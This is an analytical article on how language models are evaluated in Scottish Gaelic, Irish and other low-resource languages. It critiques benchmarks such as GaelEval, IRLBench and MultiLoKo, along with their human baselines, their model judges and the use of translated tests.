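DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick were the best of the five open-weight models, but both were 38 points behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview. After correction for guessing, their score of 45.0% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers. Devine and colleagues think Google may benefit from having offered Gaelic in Google Translate since 2016, which would have brought it a lot of Gaelic text. The three Gemini models all placed in the top four, which fits this explanation, but outsiders can't see what Google trained them on.

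### Is Gemini better than fluent speakers?

Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 100 of the 120 questions (83.3%) correctly with Gaelic instructions, and the average fluent speaker got about 94 right. Devine and colleagues call the difference statistically significant because the model's score lies just above the 95% confidence interval they calculated for the speakers' average, 73.9% to 82.2%.

Their interval allows for luck in which speakers took part, but it treats the model's score as exact. Gemini would have scored differently on another 120 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty:

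standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. For Gemini, the standard error is √(0.833 × 0.167/120), or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of Gemini's score, or about 77% to 90%, which includes the speakers' 78.1%.

This overlap doesn't prove that Gemini and the speakers are equally good. Both took the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing two test-takers question by question, which removes the difficulty they share. That would probably help less here than it does with two similar models, because people and models find different things hard. The Gaelic speakers scored far above Gemini on tags and formulaic expressions but below it on relative clauses. In Irish, McGiff and colleagues found only weak correlations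 between models and people across their eleven grammatical categories, the highest being 0.47.

The speakers also had their instructions in English, so the comparable Gemini score is 80.0%, which is inside the speakers' interval. Comparing the speakers with Gemini's 83.3% counts only the better of the model's two attempts.

The average also hides how much the speakers differed. The width of their interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between individuals. If their scores followed a rough bell curve, about a third of them did better than Gemini. One speaker got 118 questions right.

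Claims that programs have outdone people at language are older than Gemini and have often rested on weak comparisons. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed such claims and found them ungrounded, but acknowledged that there was no good evidence for the opposite claim either. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) call for more rigorous and more openly described human baselines. GaelEval does well on openness, since Devine and colleagues report how they found the speakers, when each one began to learn Gaelic and how long they took.

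The test was loosely controlled. People took it online, and their times ranged from 12.5 minutes, about six seconds a question, to 165 minutes. Some may have rushed, and others may have looked things up. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, and a person could leave up to ten blank and stay in the sample. These problems push the average in different directions, so it is hard to know whether 78.1% is too high or too low.

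Devine and colleagues contrast their result with that of Irish-BLiMP, on which the speakers beat every model. The difference probably comes more from the models than from the languages. GPT-5 scored below the speakers on both tests, and McGiff and colleagues published Irish-BLiMP in October 2025, before Gemini 3 was available. The Gaelic result suggests that in early 2026 two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, were about level with a group of fluent volunteers on difficult written grammar.

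### Learners ahead of native speakers

The average for fluent speakers combines groups with very different scores. The figure in the second row follows from the other averages, but GaelEval doesn't report it.

| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, who learned Gaelic before the age of five | 12 | 70.9% |
| Near-native speakers who began at 12 or later | 11 | about 83.0% |
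| Advanced speakers, who all began at 12 or later | 7 | 82.6% |
| *All fluent speakers* | *30* | *78.1%* |
| Upper-intermediate learners, not counted as fluent | 4 | 73.1% |

The 18 fluent speakers who learned later averaged 82.9%, half a question below Gemini's best score. Gemini is ahead of the whole group only because the native speakers did worse. Given how much individual scores varied, a 12-point gap between groups of 12 and 18 people would be unusual by chance.

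Devine and colleagues suggest that some questions involve formal language or rare constructions, which people tend to learn from courses and grammar books rather than everyday talk. A learner who has studied the rule for the article before *fh* can apply it to *fuil*, while a native speaker may never have heard the rule stated. Spelling could add to the native speaker's difficulty, because the *fh* in *fhuil* is silent and someone who says the phrase correctly every week may rarely have written it.

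To make the wrong options tempting, the expert took them from contemporary usage as far as possible. Some of these forms may be normal in certain regions, so a native speaker could lose a point for using their own dialect, while a learner who knows the textbook form would not.

After people had taken the test, a few questions were flagged as sensitive to dialect or as having more than one acceptable answer. The researchers checked these against published work on Gaelic variation, including a 2020 study by Iosad and Lamb of how noun forms differ between dialects, and dropped three of the original 123 questions. Noun forms are the test's largest category, so other questions could have the same problem. The researchers could look for such questions by counting which wrong options the 12 native speakers chose. If most of the speakers chose the same wrong option on a question, that option is more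 likely to be a feature of their Gaelic than a mistake.

The scores therefore measure how closely people and models follow the written norm in the reference grammar, as the expert applied it. This is probably the right thing to measure for a program that corrects learners' essays, but it is a poor basis for saying that a model knows Gaelic better than people who grew up speaking it. Models also learn mostly from written text, so Gemini may outscore the native speakers for the same reason that the learners do.

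The sample makes firm conclusions harder, and Devine and colleagues acknowledge that it is small and unrepresentative. Scottish Gaelic has roughly 60,000 speakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Gaelic in the Digital Age* (2025), and GaelEval's participants were volunteers who saw a notice on Facebook or LinkedIn. People who take a half-hour grammar test for no reward are probably more interested in grammar than most, and elderly speakers in the islands are probably missing from the sample. The participants also rated their own fluency.

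Irish-BLiMP avoids disputed forms by following *An Caighdeán Oifigiúil*, the official written standard, and excluding features of particular dialects. This gives every pair a clear answer, but it can put dialect speakers at a disadvantage. In Ulster, people say *ar an bhord* for "on the table", where speakers elsewhere say *ar an mbord*, so a pair that listed *ar an bhord* as the error would penalize a speaker from Donegal for normal Irish. McGiff and colleagues want to add dialect constructions in future. Their human baseline of 90.1% comes from three native speakers. They don't say whether these were among the three fluent speakers who wrote the pairs, which would make the baseline too high.

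### Instructions in Gaelic or in English

The language in which a model gets its instructions or questions is called the prompt language, and it seemed to have opposite effects on GaelEval's two multiple-choice tests. Models averaged 2.4 points higher on the grammar test with Gaelic instructions, and 9.55 points lower on the cultural test in Gaelic than in English. (The scores listed for the 19 models actually average out at 3.0 points higher and 10.0 lower, a difference too small to matter.)

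On the grammar test, only the standing instructions changed, because a question about the forms of *fuil* has to be in Gaelic. On the cultural test, GPT-5.2 had written every question and option in both languages, and models were scored on each version. Only the Gaelic version required a model to read Gaelic, since the English questions about Gaelic folklore could be answered without knowing the language.

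Reading skill explains the contrast between the two tests well. The cultural test requires more reading skill in Gaelic than in English, so the models with the weakest Gaelic should lose most. The two Gemini 3 models scored about the same in both versions, while GPT-5 scored 3 points lower in Gaelic and GPT-4o Mini 22 points lower. The grammar test requires the same Gaelic in both conditions, so it can show only the small effect of the instructions. Devine and colleagues contrast the gain on the grammar test with results from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in many cultures, where models often did better on low-resource languages with English prompts. Their cultural test is closer to BLEnD because it also asks for facts about a community, and the models did better in English on that test too.

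The small gain on the grammar test may still be real. Fourteen models did better with Gaelic instructions, four did worse and one got the same score. If the language of the instructions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in thirty tries. But all the models answered the same questions, and several come from the same company, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if their results were independent.

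For any single model, the change could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61 correct answers to 71. If it corrected ten wrong answers and got no new ones wrong, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it corrected 25 and got 15 new ones wrong, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The published totals don't show which happened. The models also ran at their default settings, at which the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Miller recommends having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results.

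Gaelic instructions might help a model use its knowledge of Gaelic. They might also make it follow the required format more often, since a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. The second explanation is plausible for the weakest models. GPT OSS 20B rose from 22.5% to 29.2% with Gaelic instructions, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. That model also failed to produce correctly formatted Gaelic in the translation task.

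Polished Gaelic wasn't the cause, since the instructions as printed contain a misspelling. They tell the model to choose the correct *romhainn* ("before us") where they should say *roghainn* ("option").

### Keeping the questions secret

Devine and colleagues haven't released the questions. They fear that web crawlers would copy them into the training data of future models, which could then score well by remembering the answers. TurkishMMLU, public since 2024, already faces this problem. The Gaelic test is especially vulnerable because it has only 120 grammar questions and few people could write replacements.

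Because the questions are secret, a Gaelic speaker from Lewis can't check whether people there use one of the "wrong" options. Other research teams can't test new models on the questions or repeat the work with a different group of speakers. The promised code will show how the scoring works, but nobody outside the team can reproduce a score without the questions.

The questions are also not completely secret, because the researchers sent every one to services run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Together AI. Keeping them out of training data now depends partly on what those companies do with the text.

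A benchmark can be published in part. FLORES-200 published about two thirds of its sentences and withheld the rest. Devine and colleagues could publish the three questions they dropped, which no longer affect any score and would show where they drew the line between dialect and error. They could also publish which models and how many speakers got each question right, identifying the questions only by number and category. Those results would be enough for the paired comparison between Gemini and the speakers.

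Instead, they plan to run new models on the hidden questions themselves and post the results on a public leaderboard on the website of ÈIST, a speech technology project led from Edinburgh. The project has released a program that transcribes recorded Gaelic speech, described in CLARIN-UK's *ÈIST Gaelic speech recognition tool*, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of the leaderboard. The April scores are therefore still the best guide to models' Gaelic grammar, though stronger models have been released since.

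Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched an Irish-language leaderboard on 2 June with University College Cork and the University of Limerick. By the end of June, Gemini 3 Flash was first, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also in the top three. The update, Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than any earlier Claude and that GLM 5.2 was the best open model. GPT-5 fell from second place to sixth. The leading group looks much like GaelEval's, but the ranking covers five tests, which according to University College Cork include exam questions and a safety test as well as Irish-BLiMP, so it doesn't measure grammar alone.

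At the launch, Údarás na Gaeltachta announced that models now perform at levels "comparable to humans" on Irish-language tasks, but it gave no human scores. On Irish-BLiMP in 2025, the three native speakers scored almost 17 points higher than the best model, GPT-5. Newer models may have closed that gap, but they would need to be tested on the same sentence pairs to show it.

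## Answers written in Irish and Turkish, and who marks them

A multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can write a sentence in Irish, because the model can answer a question about the forms of *fuil* with a single letter. Suppose an Irish test shows a picture of a lamp on a table and asks *Cá bhfuil an lampa?*, "Where is the lamp?" A model that picks *ar an mbord*, "on the table", from a list gets the point, although the test writer supplied the eclipsis (the change from *bord* to *mbord*). A model that has to write the answer might produce *Tá an lampa ar an bord*, which names the right place but omits the eclipsis, or it might reply in English.

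A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing its letter with an answer key, but a written answer can be right in many wordings, which BLEU and chrF handle badly. Test makers therefore need a speaker of the language or a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers.

### Exam answers in Irish

*IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests written answers using the Leaving Certificate, the exam pupils in Ireland take at the end of secondary school. Universities use the results for admission. The exam has the same content in English and Irish. The benchmark uses the 2024 papers in 12 subjects at Higher Level, the hardest, and pairs each question with its official marking scheme. It has 1,700 samples, 850 in each language, and 18% of them include a picture.

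One question has a diagram of an apparatus that makes ethyne gas by dropping water onto a solid, which the candidate has to identify (calcium dicarbide). A history question, which few people outside Ireland would think of setting, is about how the Coleraine University controversy and the civil rights movement affected Derry in the 1960s.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labels each answer correct or incorrect, given the question and the marking scheme. Separately, a language detector classifies the language of each sentence, and an answer counts as not Irish if more than half of its sentences are in English.

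| Model | English | Irish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 55.8% | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 58.4% | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 41.2% | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 66.2% | 10.7% | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 46.5% | 17.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0% | 39.7% | 23.3 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 48.4% | 2.3% | 46.1 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Tran and colleagues focus most on o4-mini, the best model in English, but GPT-4.1 was the best in Irish. They also suggest that models trained to reason step by step, such as o4-mini, lose more when they switch to Irish. The evidence for this is weak. Llama 4 Scout, which isn't a reasoning model, lost more than o4-mini. The uncertainty ranges also overlap heavily, with 12.3 to 28.2 points for o4-mini's loss and 4.9 to 20.4 for GPT-4.1's.

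The loss depended on the subject. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower in Irish than in English. In art, history and politics, it got 73 of 101 questions right in English and 74 in Irish. If writing Irish were the main difficulty, the loss should be larger in history, since a history essay requires more Irish than the name of a chemical. Technical terms may be the bigger obstacle, because a model has probably seen *déchairbíd chailciam* ("calcium dicarbide") far less often than the ordinary words of a history answer. Or the judge may be lenient with essays, which could explain why Aya Vision 8B, the weakest model in the study, passed 63% of the English questions in art, history and politics but 32% of those in science.

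The accuracy scores also count correct answers written in the wrong language. Most of the models wrote in Irish less than 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 87.2% of the time, and the rate was 6.3 points higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones. About 90% of its correct answers were therefore in Irish, so its accuracy score of 58.4% falls to roughly 52% if only answers in Irish count.

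The detector can't distinguish good Irish from bad. *Tá an lampa ar an bord* would pass as Irish, and a judge checking for the lamp's location would probably mark it correct. Tran and colleagues left out the language subjects because those papers exist in only one language and can't be compared across languages. This excluded Irish, the one Leaving Certificate subject devoted to a candidate's command of the language. IRLBench therefore makes models write in Irish but doesn't mark the quality of their Irish.

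### Answering by way of English

If a model knows the chemistry but struggles with Irish, it might do better by translating the question into English, answering it there and translating the answer back. Tran and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 as the model that answers, and with two different translators:

| Method | Correct | In Irish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 answers in Irish directly | 58.4% | 87.2% |
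| NLLB translates both ways | 53.8% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 translates both ways | 66.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 answers the English paper | 71.3% | – |

NLLB, a dedicated translation model from the No Language Left Behind project, made the results worse, probably because it garbled some questions or answers. When GPT-4.1 did its own translation, its score rose by 7.6 points, closing well over half of the gap to English. The model could read and write enough Irish for many of the questions it had failed, but it did better when it translated and solved the problem in separate steps.

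Tran and colleagues attribute the remaining 5.3 points partly to "cultural grounding", but that can't be right, because the English paper contains the same questions about the same country. Errors in the two translation steps are a simpler explanation.

### Are the Irish papers translations?

Tran and colleagues contrast IRLBench with translated English-centred tests. But according to the State Examinations Commission's *Language Scheme 2016-2019*, the division that sets the exams also "arranges translation of examination papers". The scheme doesn't specify the direction, but RTÉ's *SEC confirms error in Irish-language version of Leaving Cert Maths* reports that a formula in the Irish version of the 2022 Higher Level mathematics paper was wrong because of a faulty translation from English. RTÉ also reported that the 2014 Irish mathematics paper had an *x* where there should have been an *a*,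 while the English version was correct.

The Irish papers are very probably translations from English, at least in mathematics. The Commission may handle some subjects differently, and its scheme predates the 2024 exam. If the general practice held, the Irish half of IRLBench is a translated benchmark, though an unusual one, because the English questions were written for pupils in Ireland.

The critics' case against translated tests only partly applies to IRLBench. Such tests have a reputation for American content because of who wrote the original questions, but IRLBench has questions about Derry. The complaint about grammar still holds, since nobody chose the questions for what they would reveal about mutation or case. Critics also fear that translated tests make models look better than they are, but even the strongest models scored 13 to 20 points lower in Irish on IRLBench. Asking for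 written answers probably matters more here than where the wording came from.

Mistakes in the official translations can't explain much of that loss. In Thellmann and colleagues' study of EU20, models scored about seven points lower on faulty items, so even errors in every Irish question would account for only about half of GPT-4.1's gap. Unfamiliar terminology is a likelier cause, and it affects pupils too. The teachers' union TUI, in *Official Languages Act 2003*, complained that terms in the Irish papers sometimes differed from those used in class, a problem that the shortage of textbooks in Irish made worse.

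### Do pupils do equally well in Irish?

Tran and colleagues write that human students perform equally well in both languages, and they treat the models' gap as a weakness that people don't have. They cite no grades to show equal performance, but infer it from the fact that Ireland runs the exam in both languages and uses the results for university admission.

Equal grades wouldn't prove that pupils lose no marks by working in Irish either, because candidates who answer in Irish get extra marks. RTÉ's *Leaving Certificate Irish bonus extended to coursework from 2027* puts the traditional bonus at 5% to 10%. In one group of subjects, according to The Irish Times' older *Your questions answered*, a candidate with 70% gets another 3.5 points, which makes 73.5%. That would hide a three-point loss from working in Irish. Above 75% the bonus shrinks, and it reaches zero at 100%. A gov.ie circular,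 *Application of Bonus marks for all components of State examinations through Irish* (2026), extends the bonus to coursework from 2027.

The pupils also choose their language. Many of those who choose Irish go to schools that teach through it, and they may differ from other pupils in ways that affect their marks. According to the State Examinations Commission, pupils who choose Irish may also have the English paper beside them, so they can look up an Irish term they don't recognise, whereas the models had only the Irish version.

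A fair comparison would need the marks before the bonus, for pupils of similar ability. Pupils may well lose less than the models did, because an average loss of 13 points or more would be hard to miss in a national exam. But nobody in this study measured the pupils' loss.

### How reliable the judge is

Agreement between two markers depends partly on luck, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

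κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the markers agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "correct". Tran and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three other markers, the first of them the judge itself on a second run:

| Second marker | Answers | Same verdict | Kappa |
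|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash again | 1,000 | 88.7% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| A native Irish speaker | 150 | 82.9% | 0.66 |

The model judge disagreed with its own marks on about one answer in nine and with the speaker's on about one in six. With only 150 answers, the true rate of agreement with the speaker could plausibly be between 77% and 89%, so it may be no lower than the agreement between the two models. The exact agreement figure, 82.86%, is impossible with 150 answers but matches 116 out of 140, so ten answers may have been left out of the count. Tran and colleagues give one figure for the whole sample and none for answers in Irish alone, where a model judge is most likely to make mistakes.

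The judge's mistakes can't be random. If it misjudged one answer in six regardless of the answer's quality, a model that got everything wrong would still score about 17%. Aya Vision 8B scored 0.4% in Irish, so the judge reliably rejects very bad answers. The disputed ones are probably half right or badly expressed. An examiner in the real exam can give such answers partial marks, but IRLBench makes the judge choose between correct and incorrect. Good models are likely to produce many answers like this, so the judge may be least reliable on the models people most want to compare.

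A native speaker may not be a good marker of chemistry. The State Examinations Commission recruits examiners for their subject knowledge and gives scripts in Irish to those whose Irish is good enough. IRLBench used one speaker for a check across 12 subjects.

### Two Irish speakers and three model judges

For the quality of the Irish itself, the most direct comparison of speakers with model judges comes from *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The project's main aim was to build an open-weight Irish and English model of the same name. McInerney and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop on low-resource languages in March 2026, needed a commercial model to translate training material into Irish and wanted to know which one wrote the best Irish.

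Six models each received Irish text from Wikipedia and the Irish parliament and wrote a question and an answer based on it. A native speaker and a second-language speaker gave 120 judgements, and three model judges, versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, marked 600 samples. McInerney and colleagues turned the preferences into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

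Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the preferences.

| Rank | Native speaker | Second-language speaker | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| 2 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
| 3 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
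| 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 6 | GPT-5 Mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Both speakers ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while the model judges ranked it third. McInerney and colleagues take this as a sign of misalignment between current models and the Irish-language community. But two people ranking six models at random would agree on the winner one time in six, and below first place the two speakers disagreed with each other as much as with the models. The rank correlation was 0.09 between the native speaker and the model judges, and −0.09 between the two speakers. The 120 judgements also come to only about eight for each of the 15 pairs of models, far too few to separate models of similar quality. In this study, both the model judges and the second-language speaker were poor substitutes for the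 native speaker.

All three model judges, including Claude and Gemini, ranked a GPT model first, which is harder to put down to chance. The judges were therefore not simply favouring text from their own companies' models. McInerney and colleagues suggest that the judges' training data included so much GPT-written text that its style was familiar to them, which is plausible but untested.

The same native speaker agreed almost perfectly with a model when the task was easy. McInerney and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate each English text into Irish twice, once fluently and once in a deliberately awkward way. The speaker preferred the version meant to be fluent in 90 of 91 pairs, a kappa of 0.978. Gemini was told to make the contrast very large and did not judge the pairs itself, so the result shows only that it can tell good Irish from terrible Irish well enough to write both.

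### Turkish answers marked by speakers

*Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese. The Turkish part had 100 factual questions, 50 texts to summarise, 100 English sentences to translate and 15 conversations that depended on local customs or idioms. Three native speakers per language, all with a background in linguistics or translation, rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.76.

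| Model | Fluency in Turkish | Factual accuracy | Questions answered correctly | BLEU into Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 4.7 | 85% | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6 | 4.5 | 80% | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 26.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.5 | 3.3 | 60% | 20.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 3.0 | 55% | 15.8 |

The speakers ranked the models exactly as the automatic measures did, but this doesn't show that their ratings are unnecessary. The models ranged from a small open-weight model of 2023 to the best commercial ones of 2024, and almost any measure would put those in the right order. McInerney and colleagues compared six commercial models of much more similar quality, which helps to explain why their markers disagreed. GPT-4o already averaged 4.8 out of 5 on the Turkish scale, so the scale would barely separate the models of late 2026.

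The raters' notes on errors are more useful than their average scores. Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped case suffixes in Turkish, the smaller models often got case endings and plurals wrong, and Claude could be too blunt in sensitive conversations. The automatic marking of the factual questions accepted answers with or without the case suffix, which is fair for testing facts but means that wrong endings did not lower the score.

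Even raters who speak the language may not judge fluency and factual accuracy separately. In all three languages, each model's average scores for the two never differed by more than 0.3 points. Good models may be good at both, but raters may also trust fluent answers more than they should.

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-4, itself one of the seven models tested, rate the conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with the speakers' ratings. The researchers recommend continuing to use human assessors, ideally native speakers, for low-resource languages.

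### The Irish leaderboard

Until 2026 there was no regular ranking of models for Irish. OpenGPTX's *European LLM Leaderboard*, for example, covers 21 European languages but not Irish. The leaderboard that Údarás na Gaeltachta launched in June combines five tests, which University College Cork lists:

| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| IRLBench | Leaving Certificate questions |
| IrishQA | Multiple-choice questions |
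| Irish-BLiMP | Minimal pairs |
| IrishMultiJail | A safety test |
| Irish GDPval | A test of general language proficiency |

Gemini Flash led at the launch, ahead of larger models. At the end of June, Údarás na Gaeltachta added four models, including GLM 5.2, and they took second to fifth place behind Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 fell to sixth only because those four overtook it. Newer GPT models were due for testing in July. The website updates from a live data source, so the order may have changed.

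Údarás na Gaeltachta concludes from Gemini Flash's lead that making a model larger may improve its English at the expense of languages like Irish. It also warns users not to assume that a newer version is better, because Claude 3.7 did worse than Claude 3.5 on many of the Irish tasks. The warning is sound, but the conclusion about size is doubtful. The larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat Gemini 3 Flash Preview on GaelEval's Gaelic grammar questions, though Flash did better at translating into Gaelic. The two models may differ in training data as well as size.

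The ranking also depends on who marks the written answers. If the leaderboard kept IRLBench's original method, Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the exam answers and was also one of the top three models at the end of June. The original study shows no sign that the judge favoured Google, as Gemini 2.0 Flash came third in Irish behind two OpenAI models, but using a judge from a company with no model on the list would remove the doubt about bias.

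The speakers' rankings in the Qomhrá study are a rough check on the leaderboard. The leaderboard placed Gemini 2.5 Flash above GPT-5, as did the second-language speaker, but the native speaker ranked GPT-5 higher. Údarás na Gaeltachta plans to add tests of cultural fit and practical usefulness, as well as figures for cost and energy use.

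## Do translated and native tests rank models differently?

If a translated test gave every model ten points too many, it would still rank the models correctly. That is enough for a company choosing between two models for an Irish-language service, which only has to know which is better. A school that wants software to correct Irish homework needs an accurate score to know whether the better model is good enough. A developer who wants to improve a model's Irish needs to know what the model gets wrong. Most of the research concerns ranking, which is what translated tests do best.

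### What translation offers

Many native tests exist, but not in the languages that most need them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers on tests in languages other than English, published between 2021 and 2024, and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks weren't translations. But the collection leans heavily towards languages such as Chinese, Spanish, French and German, and low-resource languages appear far less often. Where nobody has the money or the people to write questions, translation may be the only way to get a test.

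*On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) used the translation model NLLB to extend existing tests to 198 languages. Models scored about the same on machine and human translations, and the paper calls machine translation a "reliable alternative" for estimating how well models perform in many languages. It also found that the few low-resource languages in popular datasets are a poor guide to the rest, which is a good argument for covering more of them.

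However, researchers can only make this comparison in languages that already have a human translation, and machine translators probably handle those languages better than others. Irish gives reason for caution, since GPT-4.1 did worse when Tran and colleagues had NLLB translate Leaving Certificate questions and answers for it than when it worked in Irish directly.

Translation also keeps the questions the same in every language, so harder questions can't explain a lower score in Irish than in English. Native tests can be harder in one language than in another. For *MultiLoKo*, native speakers wrote questions separately for 31 languages, and Tagalog had the second-highest average score. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) suspect that the Tagalog questions were less complex than the others.

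Translation tasks are cheaper still, because one set of sentences can be used for every language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 models' translation scores on FLORES-200 with their scores on nine multilingual benchmarks, to find out whether translation scores could stand in for the benchmarks. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and almost any test would put models of such different sizes in roughly the right order. Several of the nine benchmarks are themselves translations, and one of them, Belebele, takes its passages from FLORES-200. Agreement between these tests is therefore weak evidence of how a native test would rank the same models.

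### Latvian, Giriama and Turkish

Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), in *LAG-MMLU*, measured what a human editor adds to a machine translation. They drew 112 questions at random from MMLU, translated them into Latvian with a free online service, and had a fluent speaker correct the translations. Latvian has seven cases, and some of the corrections changed word endings. For a question about what type of ocean Columbus sailed according to the nursery rhyme, the service translated the answer "blue" as *zils*, the dictionary form, and the editor changed it to *zilu* to match the case of "ocean" in the question.

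Six models from 2024 averaged 71.3% on the raw translation and 74.3% on the edited one, and ranked in the same order on both. The difference in averages isn't statistically significant, but with 112 questions each model's score is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. The study is better evidence about the order, because the models' scores were far apart. On the edited version, o1-preview scored 84.8% and Mistral Large 2 scored 57.1%.

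The method failed for Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya, because translation systems kept mistaking it for Swahili. A native speaker translated all the questions instead. The models averaged 47.6%, which corresponds to knowing about 30% of the answers if they guessed the rest. Some of the wrong answers don't show weakness in Giriama, because the test includes things a Giriama speaker has no reason to know, such as the English rhyme about the ocean blue. Gaelic and Irish are closer to Latvian than to Giriama in that translation systems at least recognise them.

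A better translation can change how models rank. In Yukhymenko and colleagues' Turkish WinoGrande scores, Qwen3 8B tied for first among four models on the older translation but came last on the new one. The four models scored within nine points of each other on each version, so modest changes were enough to reorder them. By contrast, the translation errors that Thellmann and colleagues studied barely changed the order of eight models.

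### Local questions in 30 languages

These studies all compare one translation with another. MultiLoKo compares translated questions with native ones, in more languages than any other study here. For each language, Hupkes and Bogoychev started from the most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated the topics from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the researchers dropped every topic above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer, and two other people answered each question as a check. Translators also put the English set into the other 30 languages, so a model could take two tests in each of them, one on local topics and one on topics from the English-speaking world.

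The 11 models, mostly from 2024, ranked in the same order on both tests. This is the strongest evidence for ranking models with translated questions, but the order is based on each model's average over all the languages. Scores also ranged widely, from 2.5% for Qwen2.5 72B's chat version to 34.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The top three were within half a point of each other, so their matching order is partly luck.

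Scores in single languages changed much more. GPT-4o's scores on the two tests differed by 22 points in one language and by 14 points in the opposite direction in another. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest gaps in each direction were 21 and 15 points. Each score is based on 250 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. The errors mostly cancelled out over 30 languages, but that doesn't help someone choosing a model for one language. If one model's score in that language is 15 points too high and another's is five points too low, the translated test can easily rank them in the wrong order. Hupkes and Bogoychev report no rankings by language, so it is unclear how often this happens.

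One study reports that translated questions give a distorted picture of which languages a model is weak in. The translated and native tests had a rank correlation of 0.78 when languages were ordered by average score. For single models, the correlation ranged from 0.88 down to 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B. A company that used the translated test to decide where Qwen needed more training could easily pick the wrong languages.

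All 11 models scored even lower when Google Translate, rather than people, had translated the questions, losing between 2% and 34% of their score. The ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97), and only neighbouring models whose scores didn't differ significantly swapped places. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute the loss mainly to translations that made some questions unanswerable.

### Agreement with users' votes

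Two tests can agree on the order and both be wrong, so Wu and colleagues compared tests with an outside standard. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Wu and colleagues took the ranking as of 30 December 2024 and calculated how closely it matched the order of 30 models on several tests. These are the rank correlations for Chinese:

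| Test in Chinese | Questions | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic) | Translated | 0.855 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.818 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 0.682 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | Translated | 0.547 |
| Global MMLU (exam-style questions) | Translated | 0.487 |
| MMLU, by Google Translate | Translated | 0.473 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Translated | 0.233 |
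| XQuAD (questions on a passage) | Translated | 0.110 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap between CMMLU and the two versions of MMLU, and conclude that translating English tests isn't enough. This is the fairest comparison in the table, because all three tests consist of exam-style questions on many subjects. The result is suggestive, but with only 30 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from about 0.15 to 0.7 for Global MMLU. There is also only one native test, and it is in Chinese, which has plenty of text and hardly any inflection.

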